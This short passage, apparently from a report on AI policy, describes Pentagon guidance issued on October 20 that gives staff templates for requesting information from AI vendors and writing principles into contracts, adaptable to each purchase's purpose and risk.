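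The Pentagon followed with its own guidance on October 20. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates that staff can use to choose what information to request from vendors and to write the principles into contracts. Each part of the department must comply with the White House directives but can adapt the wording to the purpose and risk of what it is buying.
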